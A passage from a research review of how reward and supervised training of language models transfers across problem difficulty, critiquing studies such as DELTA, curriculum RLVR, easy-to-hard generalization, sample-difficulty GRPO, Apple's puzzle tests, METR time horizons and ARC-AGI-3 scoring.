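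Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what current RLVR can achieve. But they tested released models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, where pretraining had probably covered much of the necessary knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also found no improvement in pass@128 on difficulty levels that pretraining covered thoroughly, but they found large gains just beyond those levels. The two results are compatible if public benchmarks mostly resemble the levels that pretraining covered thoroughly.

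Sharpening can also produce a real gain on a held-out difficulty level. If training on easy problems raises a policy's success rate on a hard problem from 2% to 60%, the policy has become much more useful, even if the base model would have found the answer in a few hundred attempts.

### Problems the base model never solved

A policy that learned to solve problems its base model never solved would challenge the sharpening view more strongly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for such cases with DELTA, a collection of programming tasks. One group of tasks comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the pretraining data is very unlikely to have contained solutions.

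In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. GRPO training that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped at first, but fully correct programs remained extremely rare. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

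The 12,800 failed attempts suggest that the base model's average success rate was below about 0.02%, so raising it to nearly 100% goes far beyond what is ordinarily called sharpening. Unlike ordinary RLVR, the training also gave partial credit, which showed which failed programs were closer to working. But on a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit produced no fully correct programs.

The model could also learn the tape puzzles after training on certain other puzzle families. After some basic puzzles, one group of models trained on recognising colour patterns, and another trained on reading the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. Only the group trained on patterns went on to solve the tape puzzles, probably because those also depend on finding a pattern. The two families were about equally hard for existing models, so a schedule based on difficulty alone would not have favoured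 either one.

DELTA also includes a test of held-out difficulty levels, in which the model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six types of basic problem and tested it on harder versions, such as ones with more complex shapes or faster objects.

| Test level | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic (trained) | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
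| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |

Before training, the model rarely solved any of the harder versions. Training also raised the success rate on combinations of two trained features, such as a moving box with gravity, to 60–70%. Combining mathematical skills had worked much less well in the OMEGA experiments. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can join two pieces of code without inventing a new method. Success stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever.

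### Levels defined by the first success

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, chose what to train on by how many attempts each problem took to solve. They sampled up to 256 answers to each problem and recorded the number of the first successful attempt, averaged over three runs. They called problems solved on the first attempt Easy, those solved by the 8th Medium, by the 32nd Hard and by the 256th Frontier. They called problems with no success in 256 attempts Beyond.

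These labels are noisy near the borders. If a model solves a problem once in 32 attempts on average, the number of attempts it needs for its first success has a standard deviation of about 18, even when averaged over three runs. Such a problem could easily be labelled either Hard or Frontier.

Each round of training started with these measurements. The model then learned from a stronger model's solutions to ten Frontier and ten Beyond problems, and then trained with GRPO on a range of levels that always included Beyond. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than the base models' average, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points lower than that average.

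This result does not refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a stronger model can add new solutions. The stronger model's examples, though few, may account for some or most of the gain. The test benchmarks also weren't divided by the five levels, so the 9.8 points don't measure transfer to a level left out of training.

Cai and colleagues also counted the problems that each base model failed to solve in 256 attempts. There were 538 such cases across the five models, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The trained models also failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved. Some gains and losses would occur by chance. A problem with a 0.5% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 28% of the time, and a second set of 256 attempts would probably solve it without any training. Chance alone would not make gains so much more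 common than losses, but running the base models a second time would show how many of the 226 gains to attribute to it.

The counts also conflict with the paper's benchmark scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86. The average gain in pass@256 is probably more reliable than the number of problems that changed status.

### Missing skills and missing combinations

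A model can fail a hard problem because it lacks a necessary skill or because it can't combine the skills it has. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of reward training depends on which is the obstacle. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reward training can amplify them. If it has every skill but almost never combines them correctly, it may first need examples of combinations or partial credit. If it lacks a skill, it probably needs to learn that skill some other way.

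Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu used supervised training to teach three small models different things, then ran the same GRPO procedure on each. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems, in percent, before and after GRPO.

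| Taught beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

In the third row, all three models could perform F and G separately almost perfectly, but two learned nothing from reward. A hundred examples of combinations were enough to make learning from reward possible. Knowing the separate steps therefore doesn't guarantee that reward training can teach a model to combine them.

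Gemma is the exception in that row. It solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but GRPO still worked. Qu later found that before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If test problems were solvable at the same rate, a sample of 150 would contain none about 64% of the time. So Gemma quite likely had some starting ability that the smaller test sample missed by chance.

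The models in the second row almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, though they could use it within a sequence. A test of separate skills can therefore miss a skill that the model has, which complicates Qu's framework. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring separate skills improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions. Training also covered every sequence length in the test, so the results concern what makes a level learnable rather than transfer to an untrained one.

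### What many attempts can settle

Pass@k at large k can show that a model is able to solve a problem, but not that it is unable to. After 256 failed attempts at one problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's success rate is still about 1.2%. Language models generally give every text some tiny probability, so even an untrained model would write a correct solution given enough attempts. Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Cog-DRIFT* and argue that improvement within a limited number of attempts is what matters, since training is also limited in this way.

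Large k also makes guessing more successful. Answers in the American AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 12% chance of producing the right answer to a given problem within 128 attempts, and about a 64% chance within 1,024. Checking the reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did for a few problems and Zhang and colleagues did for all of them, largely removes this difficulty. Guessing is much less of a concern for programming tasks with thorough tests.

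The result also depends on how varied the answers are, which is affected by the amount of randomness in sampling. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time gains little from extra attempts. When a base model overtakes its trained version at k = 128, the trained model may have lost the ability to solve some problems, or it may only try fewer approaches under those sampling settings.

Comparing pass@1 and pass@k on the held-out level alone, before and after training, helps show what training changed. If pass@1 rises and pass@k barely moves, training has mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, unless pass@k was already close to 100%. If both rise from near zero, the model can now solve more problems in a practical number of attempts. Neither pattern shows whether the model first learned the solution method in pretraining. Determining that requires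 knowing what the pretraining text contained.

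## Experiments on existing benchmarks sorted by difficulty

Problem generators and custom pretraining give researchers exact control over difficulty, but the problems are artificial. Other researchers have sorted the questions in existing benchmarks by difficulty and trained models on only one part of the range. Some found that easy training data is nearly as useful as hard data, while others found that hard data is far better or that neither transfers very far across difficulty levels.

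### Supervising only the easier tasks

Some of this work began with the difficulty of supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge. People train language models by writing answers for them to copy or by judging their answers, and both require someone who can recognise a good answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that physicists who have doctorates or are studying for them get as many as 40% of some specialised problems wrong. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, argue that systems trained this way would be limited by human ability. If skill carried over from easy tasks to hard ones, people could supervise a system only on tasks they can judge reliably, and it would still improve on the harder ones.

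Hase and colleagues tested this on school science questions, high school and college science questions, general-knowledge trivia and the GSM8K word problems. They sorted the questions by six human measures, including grade level and number of reasoning steps, and by one model-based measure. In GSM8K, for example, easy problems took 2 or 3 steps and hard ones 6 to 11. They then measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

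$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The experiments compared scores on hard test questions after training on easy data, hard data or no data. For models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, training on easy data usually achieved 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard data achieved over no training.

This ratio doesn't show how large the benefit was. If hard data raises a score from 60% to 70% and easy data raises it to 67%, easy data recovers 70% of the gap. The ratio is the same if hard data raises the score only to 61% and easy data to 60.7%.

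The training was also light, and one method only put eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt, without changing its parameters. Ten high school questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data draws out knowledge the model already has, regardless of that knowledge's difficulty. They add that the benefit may start to decline when the gap between training and test difficulty is large enough.

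Sun and colleagues expected an evaluator trained on easy problems to remain useful on hard ones, because judging a solution is often easier than producing one. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as the tasks people can supervise and used the questions from levels 4 and 5 without their answers. Their main evaluator, a process reward model, predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. It can help choose among many sampled answers or supply the reward for training a policy.

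Weighting a vote over sampled answers by the evaluator's scores beat a plain majority vote, and the advantage was greater on the harder levels. Using the evaluator for reward training helped much less on those levels. The table gives the percentages of test problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved with one answer per problem.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
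| Then PPO on levels 1–3, checking final answers | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Then PPO on all levels, with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Imitation only, all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 |

The second row is the true test of held-out levels, because the third row's reward training included hard questions. The test set has 500 problems, 262 of them at levels 4 and 5, judging by the scores. PPO on the easy levels therefore solved one more hard problem than imitation alone, and PPO with the evaluator solved three more. With weaker imitation data, the gains were five and seven problems.

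Sun and colleagues emphasise that their best policy, with human supervision on easy problems only, scored 34.0% overall, while the best earlier policy trained on all levels scored 33.0%. Almost all of the improvement over imitation came from levels 1 to 3, so this result only weakly supports their hope that supervision on easy problems helps with harder ones. The voting results support it better, but they concern the evaluator's transfer to harder problems, and the policy itself may transfer much less.

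### Which problems to reward

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which problems to buy if a budget covers only a tenth of a dataset. They ran each model five times on every GSM8K training problem, picked a tenth of the problems by success rate, and trained on them with GRPO for 1,000 updates of one problem each. The table gives the gain on the GSM8K test set in percentage points. The number in brackets is the percentage of updates in which the model's sampled answers included both right and wrong ones.

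| Model | Easiest tenth | Medium tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (3.7) | 26.7 (24.5) | 34.2 (34.1) | 29.5 (19.0) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (7.8) | 24.3 (18.9) | 39.4 (29.5) | 34.9 (18.4) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (6.6) | 28.5 (23.3) | 37.3 (40.2) | 36.2 (21.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (20.9) | 39.4 (42.0) | 40.3 (55.2) | 39.4 (39.3) |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems worked best for every model, which may be because more of the updates carried a usable signal (bracketed figures). Qwen3-4B got a usable signal from about 37 updates on the easiest problems and 341 on the hardest. Llama started with a much lower score, so even its easiest problems fairly often produced groups with both right and wrong answers, and training on them gave 91% of the gain from the hardest. The experiment fixed the total number of updates, but the number with a usable signal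 varied.

The gains are also suspiciously large. To gain 39 points, Qwen3-14B must have started below 61%, which is low for such a model on school word problems. Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer in a form the checker can parse.

"Hardest" is imprecise here too, because five attempts per problem leave many ties. In a related experiment with 1,000 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B solved 409 of them at most once in five attempts, so the hardest tenth was probably little harder than the next two or three tenths.

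Pikus and colleagues also claim better transfer to much harder problems, based on 15 questions from the 2025 AIME contest. With eight attempts at each question, the untrained Qwen3-4B solved five, the version trained on the hardest tenth solved six, and the version trained on the medium tenth solved four. Each trained version differs from the untrained model by only one question, which is not evidence for either kind of training.

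*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with the same algorithm, GRPO. The experiments used MATH problems, sorted by how many of the base model's eight attempts succeeded. The model solved easy problems every time, hard ones never, and medium ones sometimes. The figures are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

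| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

Training on hard problems clearly gave the worst results for the two Qwen models. Training on medium problems was at best slightly better than training on the whole dataset. The 1.5B model's lead with medium problems was 0.45 points, which is less than the 0.67 points that one more success on AIME 2024, a 30-problem benchmark, would add to the five-benchmark average. The definition of "medium" also varies. In one passage it covers every problem with at least one success, which would include the easy ones.

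The easy row gives some evidence of easy-to-hard transfer. Training the 7B model on problems it had solved eight times out of eight raised its OlympiadBench score from 30.1% to 38.1%. Training on medium problems raised it to 41.7%, and training on hard ones lowered it to 27.7%. Part of the gain may again come from learning the answer format, since this model had no instruction tuning.

### What easy, medium and hard problems reinforce

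To see why training on hard problems worked so badly, the same study trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each group. The untrained model scored 64.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set. After training on a single problem, it scored 65.0% to 68.6% if the problem was easy, 64.6% to 72.0% if it was medium, and 48.0% to 71.4% if it was hard.

The model never earned a reward when trained on three of the ten hard problems, and those runs ended close to their starting scores. Of the other seven runs, four raised the MATH-500 score and three lowered it. None of the 30 runs solved any of the test problems that the study classed as hard.

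In one of the harmful runs, the problem was a geometry question with the answer 40, and the model sometimes wrote just "40" with no working. The checker rewarded these responses because the answer was correct, so training reinforced them. Over 58 updates, the average length of the model's answers on other problems fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, so a lucky guess on a hard problem has an especially large effect on training.

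Some problems look hard because the question or the reference answer is faulty. In one problem about how much Henry spent on pills over 14 days, the reference answer of $41 is the cost for a single day, so the model's correct answer of $574 received no reward. Any method that ranks problems by how often models fail them will place such problems at the hard end.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also examines changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The study scored each feature by how strongly it responds to words associated with reasoning, then tracked those scores during training.

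- Easy problems mainly strengthened features for direct answers and basic calculation, and weakened those for longer deliberation. The model's answers became shorter.
- Medium problems strengthened both calculation and multi-step reasoning, including features that respond to words for checking a proof or drawing a conclusion.
- Hard problems produced the most new features, 35 compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. They also suppressed the most existing reasoning features, and many of the features they strengthened respond to surface details such as the letters that label points in a diagram.

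These descriptions fit the scores, but they are interpretations of which words activate a feature, and they come mostly from one small model. The difficulty groups were also less distinct than their names suggest. In the one-problem runs, the model's success rate at the start of training was 70–88% on easy problems, 59–81% on medium ones, and 43% on the "hard" problem that helped most.

Rewording hard problems made them more useful for training. The study hid a number from each question, supplied the original answer and asked the model to recover the number. The 1.5B model averaged 36.9% after training on these versions, compared with 31.9% after training on the originals. The mathematical content was nearly the same, so much of the difficulty of training on hard problems seems to be that the model rarely solves them in their original form.

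### Ten bins, trained one at a time

The studies so far divide difficulty into a few groups, and most report a single score for the whole test. Kordi and colleagues measured performance for each pairing of training and test difficulty. They used the ten bins described in the first section, ranked by the results of thousands of language models. Two newer Qwen3 models not used in the ranking also did steadily worse from the easiest bin to the hardest.

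The six benchmarks were ARC (school science), GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). Kordi and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each difficulty bin, for a total of 420 training runs. They tested each trained model on the other nine bins and subtracted the same model's score before this training.

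Gains were largest in bins close to the training bin and shrank with distance. In distant bins, the trained model often did worse than the untrained one, whether those bins were easier or harder. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale upward. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on the hardest bins lowered the same model's scores on easy questions.

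Training on ARC changed almost nothing at any distance between training and test difficulty. Training on GSM8K transferred moderately for the Qwen models and almost not at all for the Llama models. Kordi and colleagues conclude that training on only easy or only hard data doesn't give consistent gains across difficulty levels, and that earlier work may have overestimated transfer.

These experiments used supervised training on reference answers, so the results don't measure the effects of reward training. In multiple-choice benchmarks such as ARC, the reference answer can be a single letter, and learning to copy letters teaches little that could carry over to harder questions. For MATH, training on the supplied solutions lowered every model's score, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions sampled from language models where they could get them. The hardest problems presumably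 kept their original solutions more often. If so, the hard bins differed from the easy ones in the style of their training text as well as in difficulty.

The bins are also small, with about 130 problems each in GSM8K and about 76 in MuSR. Kordi and colleagues left two other benchmarks out of their main results because the models showed no real sign of learning from fewer than 55 examples per bin, and MuSR's bins are not much larger. Small bins also make the test scores noisy. A score near 50% on 130 problems has a standard error of about 4 points, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any one cell.

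The grid leaves the diagonal blank because those cells would test a model on its own training questions. There are therefore no scores for held-out questions from the trained bin, which would show how large a gain there was to transfer. Kordi and colleagues also limited each test answer to 256 tokens, which could cut off long solutions to hard problems. They used a single bin in every run and did not test mixtures, which the puzzle experiments suggest can behave very differently.

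### Why the results differ

The five studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Training | Difficulty groups | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Prompt examples or imitation | Easy and hard ends of seven scales, mostly human | Training on hard data |
| Sun and colleagues | Imitation, then reward | MATH levels 1–3 and 4–5 | Training on all levels |
| Pikus and colleagues | Reward | Tenths, by one model's success rate | Training on other tenths |
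| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Reward | Three groups, by one model's success rate | Training on the full dataset |
| Kordi and colleagues | Imitation | Ten bins, by thousands of models | No training |

The same result can look strong or weak depending on the comparison used. Suppose a model scores 50% on hard questions before training, 52% after training on easy data and 52.5% after training on hard data. Easy data gives 80% of the gain from hard data, which sounds like strong transfer. A grid like Kordi and colleagues' would show the same result as a gain of 2 points, which looks weak. Sun and colleagues' imitation results are an extreme case. Scores on the hard levels were 14.9% after training on easy levels and 13.7% after training on all levels, so easy data matched the full dataset, although neither did well.

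Human difficulty labels can also make transfer look easier than it is. They agree only weakly with model-based difficulty, so the "easy" and "hard" groups overlap in how hard they are for the model. This overlap can't fully explain the transfer Hase and colleagues found, because they got similar results with their model-based measure, and the models they tested did worse on harder questions by every measure.

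Coarse difficulty groups hide variation. If training raises the score by 4 points in one hard bin, leaves the next unchanged and lowers the hardest by 4, combining them into a single "hard" group shows no effect. Studies that use only two groups, easy and hard, can therefore miss both the transfer to nearby levels and the decline at more distant ones.

Imitation and reward training also differ in which problems they can learn from. GRPO learns nothing from problems that the model always or never solves, but imitation can still train on their worked solutions. Pikus and colleagues' poor results with easy problems therefore don't contradict Hase and colleagues' good ones.

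### Disagreements that remain

The two studies' findings on hard problems in reward training are mostly compatible. A policy with a 10% chance of solving a problem will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time and eight in a row 43% of the time, so the problems it fails on every attempt can include some it is able to solve. Qwen3-4B soon produced a mixture of right and wrong answers on GSM8K's hardest problems. On many of the hard MATH problems, training apparently did not produce such a mixture, or it rewarded bad reasoning. Both studies support training on problems that the current policy sometimes solves, but they differ on whether problems with low success rates are better than those with moderate ones. The answer probably depends on how often successes come from shortcuts.

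Training on easy data raised scores on hard questions in Hase and colleagues' study but sometimes lowered them in Kordi and colleagues' study. The choice of comparison can't explain the disagreement, because both studies compared their results with untrained models. One possible reason is that Hase and colleagues' main model was a base model, which could benefit from examples of the question format at any difficulty. Kordi and colleagues' models were already instruction-tuned, so they had less to gain from such examples, and retraining all their parameters on a narrow set of questions could do more harm. Nobody has separated these factors in one experiment. Neither result supports relying on easy data when the gap in difficulty is very large.

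Transfer from hard to easy problems is also unsettled. Pikus and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on the 409 GSM8K problems that it had mostly failed, and it scored 84% on the test set. If 41% of the test problems were that hard, the policy must have solved at least 73% of the easier ones, despite training on none. Kordi and colleagues often found losses on easy questions after training on hard ones, and training only on five-number Countdown puzzles left Qwen unable to solve two-number puzzles. So we can't assume that reward training protects easier skills or that imitation damages them. A direct test would train the same model on the same difficulty bins by both methods and include new problems from the trained bin as a reference.

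## What tests of released models can and cannot show

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the training levels themselves. Most people who test language models start with a finished model that a company has trained by reward on tasks it chose. Companies rarely publish which tasks and difficulty levels they used or how often each appeared. Tulu 3 is an exception because its developers named their training problems, so readers know that the reward training covered all five levels of MATH.

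Without knowing which difficulty levels a model was trained on, an outsider has only its score at each level, and often no base-model scores for comparison. Suppose a released model solves 95% of small puzzles, 50% of medium ones and 2% of large ones. The developer may have trained it only on small puzzles, and the skill partly carried over to larger ones. Training may instead have included large puzzles that the model never solved, so it got no reward to learn from. Or training may have covered every size and made each step reliable, but small errors still add up over a long solution. A high score on large puzzles is just as ambiguous, because the developer may have trained the model on them.

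### Apple's puzzles of rising size

This problem was central to a well-known dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles with adjustable size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended working, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

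One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the large ones, even with many attempts per puzzle. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were far from the token limit.

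Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models lack "generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning. The scores can't establish this claim about how training generalised without a record of which puzzles and sizes the training included. The same paper describes a similar difficulty with contest mathematics. Reasoning models had a larger lead over ordinary models on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, perhaps because the newer problems require more reasoning or because the older ones leaked into training. People scored higher on the 2025 contest and the models scored lower, which suggests a leak. Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles partly to avoid this uncertainty, but the Tower of Hanoi is old and widely studied, so its solutions could easily have been in the training data too.

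A sudden fall to zero doesn't show that a skill stops working at some size, either, because small errors compound over many moves. If a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.9% of the time, the pⁿ model predicts 77% success with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. It would have about a 66% chance of failing all 25 attempts at the 12-disk puzzle. But compounding errors can't explain why the models wrote less reasoning for larger puzzles.

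*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the failures to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a complete list of moves takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. But most models had already failed before nine disks, and a nine-disk list needs only about 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* acknowledges this and proposes that the models cut their answers short, since some of them wrote that they wanted to avoid excessive length. The models could also write a short program that generates the full solution, but this is limited evidence of skill because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

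*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested models on the Tower of Hanoi. No answer reached the 30,000-token limit, and the paper concludes that the limit was not the main constraint. This rules out forced truncation, but the models may still have stopped early.

The objection to River Crossing, another of the puzzles, is decisive. Pairs of people must cross a river in a boat with k seats, under rules about who may be left with whom. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for four or more pairs, so the puzzle had no solution with six or more, and a score of zero at those sizes is not evidence about any model's ability.

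These scores are also a poor guide to current models because Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. The next test shows how much has changed since then.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ranks tasks by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. For most tasks, METR pays experts to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed.

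As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon comes from a logistic curve fitted to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, this is the Rasch model from the first section, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Setting P to 80% gives t = h/4^(1/b), so with b = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about 4 hours for the same model at 80%. Someone who needs dependable work should therefore expect it only on much shorter tasks than the headline figure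 suggests.

Even the 50% figure can hide a sharp split between tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So how long a task takes people isn't enough to predict whether GPT-5 can do it.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

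Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. If a model solved three of five very long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from about 15% to 95%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the effect on one estimate, a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

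Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) responds to this shortage. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, and the one-week figure is presumably the task length at which models succeed half the time. Results were worse on tasks that depend on judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

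Success rates also vary with the kind of work in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. These rates are not directly comparable with a horizon of a working week, which would suggest higher ones. METR's experts start each task without background knowledge, so they take longer than a company's own staff would. Researchers may also give an agent vague or impossible requests, which METR's tasks are designed to exclude.

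None of these results shows how far reward training carried over to longer tasks. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so a developer could build training tasks of the same kind and length. If a model trained on one-hour tasks learned to complete week-long ones, it would get the same horizon as a model trained on week-long tasks. Longer horizons are good evidence that models can do more, whether they trained on long tasks or generalized from shorter ones.

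### Private environments in ARC-AGI-3

Keeping test tasks secret removes part of the uncertainty. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation included a game only if at least two of ten people from the general public finished it the first time they played it.

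The games form three sets:

| Set | Games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing released models through their developers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | Scoring entries in the foundation's competition |

ARC Prize made the public games easier for both people and AI. The private games are harder, and ARC Prize deliberately gave them different mechanics, with little overlap. A model that does well on the public set and badly on the private one may be struggling with greater difficulty, unfamiliar rules or both, so the gap between its scores can't measure transfer to harder levels. ARC Prize does not put public scores on its official leaderboard.

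The scores also measure efficiency. On each level, ARC Prize divides a strong human player's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more. A score of about 63% could come from a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or from one that got full scores on some levels and failed others.

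When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model on the semi-private set, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's later results pages report 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). These scores come from ARC Prize's standard test software, which it treats as the fair comparison between models. On the day of the 62.7% result, Astra also scored 99.9% with different software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of the game. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference comes from the test setup. Better record-keeping may account for much of it, because a long game produces more grid images than a model can easily keep in its input.

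The software around a model can greatly change its test score. In an earlier case, a program built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on one public game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but its score on another stayed at 0.0%. The original zero on the first game reflected how the model was connected to the game at least as much as any fixed limit on its ability.

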